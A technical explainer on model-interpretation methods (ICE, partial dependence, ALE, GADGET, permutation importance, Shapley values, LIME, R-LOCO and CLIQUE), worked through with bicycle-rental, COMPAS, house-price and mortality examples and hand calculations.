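An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the case's other features keep their observed values. For case i, its height at the value v is

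ICE_i(v) = f(v, other features of case i)

The partial dependence (PD) curve is the average of these curves over all n cases:

PD(v) = (1/n)·Σ ICE_i(v)

To find the partial dependence at 8 am, the analyst changes the hour to 8 in every record, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE curves because the average curve can hide the individual relationships. For f = s·x, the ICE curves would form a cross, with half of the lines rising and half falling. But thousands of curves on one plot cover each other up, as *VINE* (2019) points out, and the plot doesn't show which other feature separates the curves.

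Accumulated local effects (ALE) average slopes instead of predictions:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[slope in x | x = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest value of x up to v. At each value z, the average covers only cases whose own x is close to z. The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero. In practice, the analyst divides the range of x into intervals and finds how much each case's prediction changes when x goes from the lower to the upper end of its interval. The analyst then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages. This method also works for decision trees, which have no useful slopes. It takes two predictions per case, while a PD curve takes one per case for every point on the curve.

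ALE curves can also hide opposite effects. For f = s·x, half of the slopes at every x are 1 and half are −1, so the ALE curve is flat, like the PD curve.

### How GADGET finds the two kinds of day

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, present a method called GADGET, which divides the data into regions where a feature has nearly the same effect on every case. With ICE curves, it works as follows:

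1. Centre the curves by subtracting each curve's own mean. One record may have a higher curve than another just because the weather was better, and only differences in shape are evidence of interaction.
2. Measure the spread. At each value of the feature, add up the squared distances between the centred curves and their average, then sum over all the values.
3. Try every possible split of the data on every candidate feature, and keep the one that leaves the smallest total spread in the two parts.
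4. Repeat within each part until further splits bring too little improvement.

For f = s·x, the spread at each x is proportional to x². Splitting on s leaves identical lines within each half, so the spread drops to zero. With ALE, the method compares the slopes of cases in the same interval. The first step is then unnecessary because a slope doesn't depend on the height of the curve.

In a noisier test, the outcome contained 3·x1 when x3 was positive and −3·x1 otherwise. The PD curve of x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the data at x3 = −0.003, close to the true value of 0, and removed 98.6% of the spread in the curves of x1. An earlier method, REPID, is the special case of GADGET that uses PD curves, has one feature of interest and can split on any of the others. REPID produces different regions for each feature, while GADGET can find one set of regions for several features.

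The search can find splits even where features do not interact, so Herbinger and colleagues first use a permutation procedure to choose which features to include. They shuffle the outcomes among the cases, which breaks any link with the features but preserves the correlations between features. They then refit the model, measure each feature's spread, and repeat the whole process many times. They keep a feature only if its spread in the real model is larger than in 95% of the shuffled runs. In one simulation, only x1 and x2 interacted, but x3 was nearly a copy of x2. GADGET also split on x3 when given all the features, but not after this selection. Herbinger and colleagues do not call the procedure a formal test, because shuffled outcomes represent only one of many situations without interactions.

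The model for the bicycle data is a random forest trained on ten features. Its feature effects were estimated with ALE because some of the features, such as season and temperature, are correlated. The permutation procedure kept only two features, the hour and whether it is a working day. GADGET then split the data once, between working days and days off, which removed 88% of the spread in the effects of these two features.

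The selection step probably missed an interaction between temperature and hour. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET divided the working days by temperature, and the spread in the effect of the hour fell by a further 15%. If the hour's effect depends on temperature, temperature's effect must also depend on the hour. Yet the spread in temperature's effect was smaller in the real model than in nearly all the shuffled runs. A forest trained on shuffled outcomes fits random patterns, so the spread expected by chance can exceed the spread from a weak but real interaction. The forest's features also included the number of casual riders, who are presumably part of the total it was predicting, and this may have left less for temperature to explain.

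Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to data that the news organization ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. After cleaning, the data cover 3,373 defendants. The model uses age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender to predict whether a defendant is rated as high or low risk for violent crime. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by prior crimes. Splitting them into these four regions removed 86% of the spread. Predicted risk is high at around age 20. It falls quickly with age for defendants with few prior crimes, but only slowly for those with more than four.

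On average, the model predicts a slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants. The gap is small for younger defendants with many prior crimes and for older ones with few, but larger in the other two groups. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that affects some groups more than others. Compression, the flattening of the probability curve near 0 and 1, could produce the same pattern, because the two groups with small gaps are those with the highest and lowest predicted risk. Repeating the analysis on log odds would help distinguish these explanations, though the larger gaps in predicted risk exist under both. These results don't show how COMPAS itself works, because the model only approximates its ratings.

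### Regional averages, agreement and additive models

Scholbeck and colleagues report a single number for each region instead of a curve. They calculated how much a model's predicted house price for a Boston district rises if its homes have one more room on average. The mean effect over all districts is $5,430, with a standard deviation of about $3,700. They used a decision tree to divide the districts into four regions. In one region of 113 districts, the mean is $6,790 and the standard deviation about $2,100, so the regional mean describes those districts much better. A single number works here because the predicted price rises almost in a straight line as the extra room is added. It would not work for the hour of the day, because that curve rises and falls several times even on working days alone.

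Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace the frequent disagreements between methods for explaining the same model to two sources: interactions, which some methods count fully and others ignore, and dependence between features. Their method splits the data into regions until two chosen explanation methods give similar results. To deal with interactions, it can compare each case's ICE curve with the PD curve, which is essentially what GADGET does. They tested this on the bicycle data with boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. On records not used to find the regions, the disagreement fell to 30% of its original level after one round of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three, which can produce eight regions.

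The importance ranking also changes from region to region. Over the whole dataset, the working-day feature contributes to the variance of the predictions only through interactions, like x3 in the Ishigami function. In the early morning, no feature matters much. Later in the day, temperature matters more than the year on days off and less on working days. Agreement between methods makes the rankings easier to interpret, but it is not evidence that the model describes riders' behavior accurately.

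The model with separate curves for working days and days off is a conditionally additive local model, or CALM, which has regions built into it. A CALM's prediction is a sum with one term per feature. Each term comes from a curve, and conditions on the other features determine which curve applies. To find these conditions, the developers train boosted trees and use GADGET's measure of spread to search for splits. They then fit the curves to the data.

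A comparison on 24 datasets counted only differences larger than the variation between test runs. CALMs were more accurate than ordinary additive models, which have one curve per feature, on 11 datasets and about equal on 13. Against additive models that also include surfaces for pairs of features, CALMs were more accurate on one dataset, equal on 12 and less accurate on 11. They needed only about eight more curves than an ordinary additive model, so they are a reasonable choice when people have to read the model and can accept some loss of accuracy.

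The curves of a CALM describe its predictions exactly, but curves drawn for an existing model lose some information. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) used *Effector*, a software package for regional effects, to measure this loss for a neural network they trained on the bicycle data. One PD curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance of the network's predictions, and splitting the curves for the hour and temperature raised this to 90.2%. Splitting the hour's curve alone accounted for 18.7 points of the increase. Splitting the working-day effect would have added 5.5 points by itself, but it added nothing once the hour's curve was split, because both splits describe the same interaction.

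### Predictions where there are no data

Partial dependence has another weakness when features are correlated. To calculate it at 35 °C, the analyst assigns that temperature to every record, including those from January nights. The training data contain no January nights that hot, so the model's predictions for those records are unreliable. The hour and working-day features don't have this problem, because every hour occurs on both working and non-working days.

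In the extreme case, two features are always equal. Let x1 = x2, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let f = x1·x2. For partial dependence, x1 is fixed while x2 varies over its whole range, where its mean is zero:

PD(x1) = x1·E[x2] = 0

For ALE, the slope of f in x1 is x2. The cases with x1 = z also have x2 = z, so their average slope is z, and

ALE(x1) = ∫ z dz = x1²/2 + constant

In the data, the output is x1² because both features change together. The ALE curves of x1 and x2 each account for half of this.

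The PD curve shows what the average output would be if someone set x1 to a given value and left x2 alone, as an engineer with separate controls for each could do. Zero is the correct answer for this formula, but it relies on inputs such as (1, −1) that never occur in the data. The ALE curve shows how the output responds to slight changes in x1 from the values that do occur. A slight increase in x1 lowers the output where x1 is negative and raises it where x1 is positive.

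In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, the paper that introduced ALE, Apley (2016) discusses the same product for standard normal features with correlation ρ. The PD curve is again zero, and the ALE curve is ρ·(x1² − 1)/2 (the paper omits the division by 2). Apley finds it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises looking at both features together when they interact this strongly.

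Analysts usually have a fitted model rather than a known formula. The three models in the table make identical predictions whenever x1 = x2, so analysts cannot tell from the data which is right. The curves for x1 leave out constants.

| Model | PD | ALE | Average output at each x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | flat | x1²/2 | x1² |
| x1² | x1² | x1² | x1² |
| x2² | flat | flat | x1² |

Only the last column is the same for all three models, but it doesn't separate the effect of x1 from that of x2. The ALE curves differ because even a tiny step in x1 alone moves off the line the data lie on. So ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it, and it requires features that vary at least slightly independently.

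Apley's simulations meet this condition. The 200 cases lie close to the line x1 = x2, with random deviations of about 0.05 in each feature, and the true outcome is x1 + x2². A decision tree fitted to these cases greatly overestimated the output where x1 is low and x2 is high, a corner with no data. This error distorted the PD curve for x1, while the ALE curves stayed close to the true line for x1 and parabola for x2. Apley then added noise to the outcomes and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

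Extrapolation can also lead GADGET to choose the wrong regions. In a version of the GADGET test with the true split on x3, Herbinger and colleagues made x1 and x3 increasingly correlated and trained neural networks on the data. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET chose x3 for its first split in all 30 runs with both ALE and PD curves. At 0.9, it still chose x3 in every run with ALE curves, but in only 70% of runs with PD curves.

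### Permutation importance and correlated features

To calculate a feature's permutation importance, the analyst shuffles its values among the cases and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

importance = average loss after shuffling − average loss before

Shuffling pairs each value of the feature with unrelated values of the others, so it can also create impossible inputs. Take f = x1·x2 with x1 = x2 again, and suppose the outcomes equal f. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.311. The variance of the outcomes is only 0.089, so the predictions become far worse than guessing the mean. Yet x1 is redundant, because a model refitted without it could predict x2² and make no errors.

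Restricted permutation gives x1 only new values that are plausible given the other features. Here the only plausible value is the one x1 already has, so its importance is 0. This means x1 adds no information beyond what x2 provides, which matters when deciding whether to keep collecting x1. If a sensor might fail and send random values, the score of 0.311 is more useful because it measures how heavily this model relies on x1.

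For a linear regression, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling a feature raises the squared error, on average, by twice the feature's squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of its correlations with other features. More flexible models can behave very differently outside the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) fits a regression with interaction terms to the Boston house prices. The share of land zoned for large lots ranked as the most important feature. Shuffling it raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84.

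They then restricted the permutation by predicting each feature from the others and shuffling only the part the prediction missed. They did this on a transformed scale that keeps the new values within the observed range. The importance of zoning fell to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to highways became the most important features. A second restricted method gave zoning a score of 54, so the result also depends on how one restricts the permutation. Shuffling distorted the scores of a random forest much less, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and so cannot make extreme predictions.

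Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that importance measures based on unrestricted permutation are flawed. That is right for scores meant to describe realistic inputs, but restricted scores are easy to misread too. In one of their simulations, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Two of the features each have a coefficient of 1, and their correlation with each other is 0.9. The correct restricted importance of each is 0.033, lower than the 0.044 of an uncorrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.5. The same change in either correlated feature would move the outcome twice as far, but its restricted importance is lower because it adds little information beyond what the other provides.

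With GRANITE, an analyst can instead look for regions where the features are nearly independent, so both kinds of permutation give similar scores. For the boosted trees on the bicycle data, the difference between the two scores fell to 26% of its original size after one round of splits, 6% after two and 3% after three.

### How far to split

The number of regions depends on the effect method and the stopping rule as well as on the model. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET found a median of five with PD curves and seven with ALE for the same type of model. On the bicycle data, GADGET stopped after separating working days from days off, because it requires each split to achieve at least a set fraction of the previous split's improvement. Effector also split the days off by temperature and the working days by year, and reduced the typical deviation from the hour's average curve from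 96 to 55 rentals.

When an interaction is smooth, there is no natural point at which to stop splitting the data into regions. For f = x1·x2 with independent features, dividing the range of x2 into K equal parts leaves 1/K² of the spread in the curves of x1. Two regions leave 25%, four leave about 6% and eight leave about 1.6%, but no number of regions removes all of it. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, according to the paper that presents it, as they do between working days and days off.

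Small regions give noisy estimates. For the region of 113 Boston districts, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of an extra room runs from about $6,400 to $7,200. With 15 districts and the same standard deviation, it would run from about $5,600 to $8,000. Both intervals treat the model and the region's boundaries as fixed, so the real uncertainty is larger. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, although different trees can still define similar regions. CALM's developers refitted their models five times, each on 80% of the data. For 77% of the 376 features in their datasets, either all five models split the feature's curve or none did. For 71%, the other features used for the splits were also the same in all five.

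More regions also give the reader more curves to read, since each round of splits can double their number. Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to a spam filter with 57 features, which they first narrowed down to 12. Splitting into five regions then removed 67% of the spread, but still left 12 plots with up to five curves each. In a CALM, changing one feature can also change which curves apply to other features. In the bicycle model, moving from 6 to 7 am changes which temperature and year curves apply, so the prediction rises by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows.

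In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects rentals. They answered 54% correctly with a CALM's curves and 34% with a plot of the hour's main effect and heatmaps for pairs of features. Everyone saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference. Effector limits the number of curves to read by accepting a split only if it raises the share of variance explained by at least one percentage point. On the bicycle data, only the splits for the hour and temperature qualified, and the other nine features kept a single curve each.

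## A model made of linear pieces: when local scores credit features the model is not using

The working-day feature in the bicycle data changes the shape of the hour's effect. In other models, a switch of this kind decides which features the model uses at all. Take

f = a·x1 if x3 ≤ 0

f = b·x2 if x3 > 0

When x3 is negative, the output is a plane with a slope of a in x1 and 0 in x2, so changing x2 by any amount does not change the output. The formula gives the correct local coefficients, so anyone can compare a local method's scores with them.

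Many neural networks have this structure on a much larger scale. Each unit computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs max(0, s), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is on when s is positive and off when its output is zero. Almost every input is surrounded by a region where no unit switches on or off, and within that region the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its gradient at an input gives the exact coefficients of the piece that contains that input.

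In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) conclude that two widely used local methods, Shapley values and LIME, do not reliably detect which features matter at a given input, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

### A Shapley value worked out by hand

Shapley values, used above to divide the gain from tuning among settings, can also divide the difference between one prediction, f(x), and the average prediction among the features. The value of a group S of features is the average output when those features keep their values in x and the rest vary:

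v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average of the change in v when j joins a group:

φ_j = Σ [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)!/p!]·[v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, |S| is the number in the group, and the sum covers every group without j. The sum equals j's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating these values. When features are correlated, analysts must decide whether the remaining features should vary independently of the known ones. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both choices cause serious problems. The features here are independent, so the choice makes no difference.

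Suppose the three features in the switch model each have a mean of zero, and x3 is equally likely to be positive or negative. For an input with negative x3, the group values are as follows.

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x1 | a·x1/2 |
| x2 | b·x2/2 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (a·x1 + b·x2)/2 |
| x1 and x3 | a·x1 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 |
| All three | a·x1 |

If x2 joins before x3, the switch could still go either way. Half of the average then comes from the piece that uses x2, so adding x2 changes the average by b·x2/2. If x2 joins after x3, the switch is already negative and x2 adds nothing. Each case covers half of the orders, so

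φ2 = ½·(b·x2/2) + ½·0 = b·x2/4

The same reasoning gives 3a·x1/4 for x1 and (a·x1 − b·x2)/4 for x3. The three scores add up to a·x1, which is the prediction minus the average prediction of zero. With a = 1, b = 4 and the input (1, 1, −1), the scores are 0.75 for x1, 1 for x2 and −0.75 for x3. x2 gets the highest score even though it cannot change the output while x3 is negative.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for functions that are linear within each of several boxes with sides parallel to the feature axes, assuming the features are independent. A Shapley value is then a sum with one term for every box, including boxes that do not contain the input. A feature can therefore get a nonzero score even if its coefficient is zero in the input's box and it plays no part in defining the boxes.

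ReLU networks generally have pieces with slanted edges, which the theorem does not cover, but their features can also have zero slope and still get nonzero Shapley values. Take max(0, x1 + x2), where both features follow a standard normal distribution. At (−1, −1) both slopes are zero. The output is 0 and the average output is 0.56, so each feature gets a Shapley value of −0.28.

These scores all come from pieces where the feature does matter. A feature that doesn't change the output anywhere has a Shapley value of zero in this calculation, a property that Kumar and colleagues list as the dummy axiom. Amoukou and Brunel's broader claim that Shapley values credit features with no influence on the output is true only if "influence" means influence within the current piece.

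### LIME and the width of its kernel

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the predictions of f around an input. The software generates random inputs x′, runs f on them and chooses the g that minimizes

Σ π(x′)·[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(x′) shrinks as x′ gets further from the input, for instance as exp(−distance²/h²), and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The coefficients of g are the scores. The kernel width h determines how much of the surface counts as local.

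If there is no penalty and the random features are independent, the scores in the switch model are the coefficients a·(1 − q) for x1 and b·q for x2, where q is the share of the total weight that falls on inputs with x3 positive. The table uses a = 1, b = 4, standard normal features and an input with x3 = −1.

| Kernel width h | Weight across the switch, q | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
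|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.53 | 1.88 |

A narrow kernel recovers the true slopes almost exactly, while a wide one ranks the inactive feature first.

Amoukou and Brunel have no theorem for LIME, but in their tests on a switch model, LIME also gave nonzero scores to an inactive feature. They then trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 features, and computed LIME coefficients with the kernel width set to the median distance between cases, a common rule of thumb, and again with half that width. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

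Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2026) compare LIME with their own measure in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*. With the default kernel, LIME's scores mostly reflected each feature's overall effect, but much narrower kernels recovered the local structure. LIME's failure on switch models therefore depends on the kernel width. In practice the true structure is unknown, and Bladen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to choose the width in that case.

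Local linear fits can also give a feature a score with the wrong sign near the point where a model switches from one formula to another. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) uses a function equal to 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. At x2 = 2, with x1 between −0.4 and 0, a local linear fit gave x2 a clearly positive score, although raising x2 there lowers the output.

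### A failure, or an answer to a different question?

Amoukou and Brunel regard a nonzero score for an inactive feature as a failure of locality. They also see no strong reason to average over every group of features, since some groups predict the output poorly.

One can reply that a Shapley value measures something other than a slope. Kumar and colleagues describe it as an answer to why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, but they conclude that it is not a natural way to give people the explanations they want. Bladen and colleagues, who also propose an alternative, write that such nonzero scores are "not inherently a flaw" in the design of these methods but can lead to inaccurate local interpretations. Sarpong and Commey hold that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions.

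*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows how much the comparison group matters, even for a linear model. Its example uses the formula 5/3·wages + 2/3·savings to score a bank customer with wages of 40 and savings of 35. Wages have the most positive Shapley value when the customer is compared with all customers, but the most negative when the customer is compared with those who paid off their credit. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know how to get credit.

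In the switch model, the score of 1 for x2 makes sense as part of a comparison with the average. Before the switch is known, a high x2 raises the expected output. Learning that x3 is negative removes that increase, so the score for x3 includes −1 to cancel it. Someone who understands all three scores can follow this, but someone who sees only that x2 ranks first will probably conclude, wrongly, that changing x2 would change the prediction. The defence therefore holds when the user wants to know how this case differs from the average, but not when they want to know what to change.

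The slope can also miss a feature's effect. In Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' example, the slope in x1 is zero on both sides of the switch, yet at x2 = 2 a tiny step across it changes the output by 12. Shapley values credit x1 for the switch, but they don't depend on the distance to it. At the same x2, with standard normal features, x1's Shapley value is 3.75 whenever x1 is positive and −3.75 whenever it is negative.

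Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares an input mainly with similar cases instead of the whole population. In their example, the score of x1 shrinks as the input moves away from the switch. Scores from the two comparisons can have opposite signs. At the bottom of a dip in the surface, the output may be above the overall average but below that of every nearby case. A very wide neighbourhood gives ordinary Shapley values, and a very narrow one makes every score approach zero, so they recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths. They present the method as a complement to SHAP, which makes sense because people may reasonably want either comparison.

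### How R-LOCO scores groups of cases

Amoukou and Brunel's own remedy, R-LOCO, measures loss of accuracy instead of dividing up a prediction. It builds on leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, where "covariate" is another word for feature:

Δ_j = loss without feature j − loss with all features

The usual LOCO score is the average of Δ_j over all cases. R-LOCO averages over groups of similar cases:

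1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. Calculate Δ_j for every case and feature, which gives each case a list of scores.
3. Cluster the cases by these lists, so that each cluster contains cases that depend on the same features.
4. Average the scores within each cluster, and report these averages for every case in it.

A new case has no known outcome, so the method assigns it to a cluster by its distance from the cluster's members in the original feature space. (The formula in the paper adds up these distances without dividing by the number of members, which would favour small clusters.)

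In the switch model with a = 1, b = 4 and features of variance 1, suppose the clusters match the two pieces exactly. With squared error, the scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 0 and 4.25 where x3 is negative, and 0, 16 and 4.25 where it is positive. Averaging over all cases, as LOCO does, gives 0.5, 8 and 4.25. These averages don't show that x1 and x2 never matter at the same time.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one piece, the scores of features that do not define the pieces depend only on that piece's coefficients. This does not hold for the switch, x3, whose score of 4.25 is (a² + b²)/4 and so depends on the coefficients of both pieces. That is reasonable, because x3 matters by choosing between the pieces, but it means R-LOCO does not completely avoid the influence of other pieces.

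### Tests with known and unknown answers

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three artificial functions with independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. In the first, x6 acts as a switch, and the output is x1 + x2 when x6 is negative and x3 + x4 when it is positive. The second also has one switch, but uses squares and square roots. The third has two switches that determine which products of features enter the sum. For each case, they counted how many of the k active features received one of the method's k highest scores, leaving out the switches. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

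| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The drop from 94% to 67% in the last column shows how much R-LOCO depends on finding the right clusters. Grouping cases by their feature values instead of their losses reduced the first figure from 97% to 89%. The number of clusters mattered less, since any number from 2 to 20 gave at least 96% on the linear pieces.

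The 41% for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with the formula. In the first function, the Shapley value of an active feature is three quarters of the feature's value, and that of an inactive feature is one quarter of its value. Exact scores would therefore put about 80% of the active features in the top two. R-LOCO would still be ahead, but by much less. The test also favors one side of the dispute, because it counts a feature as important only if it has an effect within the current piece.

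On real data nobody knows the true local importance, so Amoukou and Brunel set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. On a diabetes dataset, zeroing the features R-LOCO chose reduced accuracy the most. On California house prices, the same was true for the top three features, but beyond that a method that looks for regions where explanations agree did slightly better. The evidence for R-LOCO is modest, because setting a feature to zero can create unrealistic inputs and a test based on lost accuracy favours a method that measures lost accuracy.

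R-LOCO is fast once trained. On the California data, it took 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases, compared with 21 seconds for SHAP and 35 for LIME. Training took 34 seconds, so R-LOCO's total time was close to LIME's but about 60% longer than SHAP's.

### What if two regions have the same losses?

Clustering by loss fails when a switch changes only the direction of an effect. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of x2·sgn(x1), where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. This is the pair of crossing lines from the bicycle section. Removing either feature adds x2² to the loss on both sides of the switch, so clustering by loss cannot separate the two regions. Methods that find regions from effect curves would separate them.

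They suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each case's list of scores, but that does not solve the problem. In the example, x2 must have a mean of zero, so it takes both signs. A case with x1 negative and x2 = −0.5 has the same expanded list as one with x1 positive and x2 = 0.5, because the output is 0.5 in both.

### CLIQUE and local model class reliance

Bladen and colleagues' measure, CLIQUE, needs no regions. For each case, the analyst replaces one feature with M values spread across its distribution, keeps the other features fixed, and averages the increase in error:

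CLIQUE = (1/M)·Σ loss(prediction with replaced value) − loss(original prediction)

The predictions come from models that were not trained on the case. If no value of the feature would change the prediction for that case, the score is exactly zero.

The table compares the measures on the switch model at (1, 1, −1), again with a = 1, b = 4 and standard normal features. The outcomes are assumed to equal f, and CLIQUE is computed with absolute error and R-LOCO with squared error.

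| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |
| R-LOCO, perfect clusters | 1 | 0 | 4.25 |
| CLIQUE | 1.17 | 0 | 1.5 |

Bladen and colleagues tested CLIQUE on noisy data from a similar model, with features uniform between −1 and 1. They divided each method's scores by that method's largest score, then averaged the absolute values over the cases where the feature was inactive. The averages were 0.04 for CLIQUE, 0.17 for SHAP and 0.28 for LIME with its default kernel. The SHAP figure matches the hand calculation, which gives an average of 1/8 for an inactive feature and a maximum of 3/4 for an active one, a ratio of 0.167. Bladen and colleagues caution that the comparison tests only for zero scores and does not rank the methods in general.

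CLIQUE is local in the other features but not in the one it scores, because it replaces that feature's value with values from its whole range. For max(0, x1 + x2) at (−1, −1), both slopes are zero, but CLIQUE gives each feature a score of 0.08 because a large enough increase in either one would make the output positive. As with permutation importance, the replacement values can also be unrealistic when features are correlated.

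Analysts who want regional results from CLIQUE have to choose the regions themselves. Bladen and colleagues divided 1,030 concrete samples at an age of 75 days. The average CLIQUE score for the amount of cement was 1.68 times as high in the younger samples as in the older ones, and the average absolute SHAP value was 1.36 times as high.

All the measures above score one fitted model or one set of fitted models, but several models may predict equally well while relying on different features. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's importance across all the nearly optimal models of a given type. In *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026) calculate a local version, ℓ-MCR, within a neighbourhood around one input, chosen so that the model or the data behave stably there. They prove that their procedure detects such neighbourhoods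 consistently, and report that in both artificial and real data it finds local patterns that global methods miss.

If two features are almost identical within a neighbourhood, a good linear model can use either one, so their importance ranges will be wide. This correctly shows that the data are not enough to determine which feature matters. R-LOCO would give both a score near zero, because either can replace the other.

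ℓ-MCR assumes that each input has a neighbourhood large enough to contain useful data but small enough for a simple model to fit. This is plausible far from a switch. Close to one, the neighbourhood must either cross the switch or shrink until it contains few cases, in which case many different models fit about equally well. R-LOCO can combine cases from distant parts of the data if they depend on the same features, so it needs fewer cases in any one place. In return, it assumes that a limited number of groups describes everyone, and it gives every member of a group the same scores.

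Both assumptions are harder to satisfy in large ReLU networks. A single layer of 100 units acting on ten features can divide the input space into as many as 19 trillion pieces, so a cluster or neighbourhood with enough cases to analyse may span many of them. If it does, R-LOCO's guarantee for clusters within one piece does not apply. The scores may still be useful if the neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, which an analyst can check by comparing the network's gradients across the cases in each group.

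## Income and mortality models: what is lost when local scores are averaged into one ranking

Analysts often use SHAP values, the Shapley scores from the previous section, to rank the features of a whole model. They calculate the values for every person in a dataset, ignore the signs and take the average:

I_j = (1/m)·Σ |φ_ij|

Here φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j for person i, and m is the number of people. The feature with the largest average ranks first. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* ranks predictors of death in children with sepsis this way. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine learning developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used such rankings.

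Analysts drop the signs before averaging because positive and negative values cancel. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the mean, so its average over the population is zero however large the coefficient is. The average is also zero for any model with independent features, if the population is the baseline.

### Two features with the same average

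Suppose a model predicts the log odds of a high income from two independent yes-or-no features. Half of the population has feature A, which adds 0.2 to the log odds. Only 2% have feature B, which adds 2.55.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for people who have the feature | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| SHAP value for everyone else | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
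| Mean squared value | 0.010 | 0.127 |
| Range | 0.20 | 2.55 |
| 95th percentile of absolute values | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 99th percentile of absolute values | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Share of people for whom it ranks first | 98% | 2% |

The usual ranking ranks the two features equally. Half of B's average comes from the 98% of people who don't have the feature, each of whom gets a small negative score.

Because this model is additive and its features are independent, a feature's mean squared value is its contribution to the variance of the output. By that measure, B accounts for 93% of the variance. Amoukou and Brunel point out that global Shapley scores can divide the explained variance directly. These scores, called Shapley effects, are never negative and can be read as percentages of the output's variance. Mean absolute SHAP values cannot be read this way, and in this example the result is very different.

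### Rare effects and changing effects in mortality data

In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues presented an algorithm that calculates exact SHAP values for tree models fast enough to score a whole dataset. One of their examples used NHANES I, a US health survey from the early 1970s. They trained boosted trees to predict the logarithm of each person's hazard, or rate of death, from 79 features. The data covered 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992.

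They plotted each person's SHAP values as dots, with one row per feature. For many medical tests, most dots lay near zero, but a long tail stretched towards higher risk. A test with a low average could therefore be extremely important for a few people. No similar tails stretched towards lower risk. They took this to mean that abnormal results can shorten life in many ways but that few can greatly lengthen it.

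These tails describe the model's predictions for unusual people, for whom there was little training data. The SHAP values are also on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 1.1 triples the predicted hazard, but a young person's risk may still be low after tripling.

The effects also changed with age. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Men had a higher predicted risk than women throughout life, but the gap was largest at 60. Lundberg and colleagues found these patterns by splitting each SHAP value into a main effect and interactions with every other feature. A single average for blood pressure or sex would not show either pattern.

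A ranking also depends on which outcome the model predicts. *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used later NHANES surveys with 47,261 people and 151 features. Platelet count ranked 75th for predicting death within one year but 12th for death within ten, while serum potassium fell from 17th to 42nd. When many features have similar average scores, a small change in score can move a feature many places, but some of the relationships changed too. High sodium raised the predicted one-year risk, while low sodium raised the predicted five-year risk.

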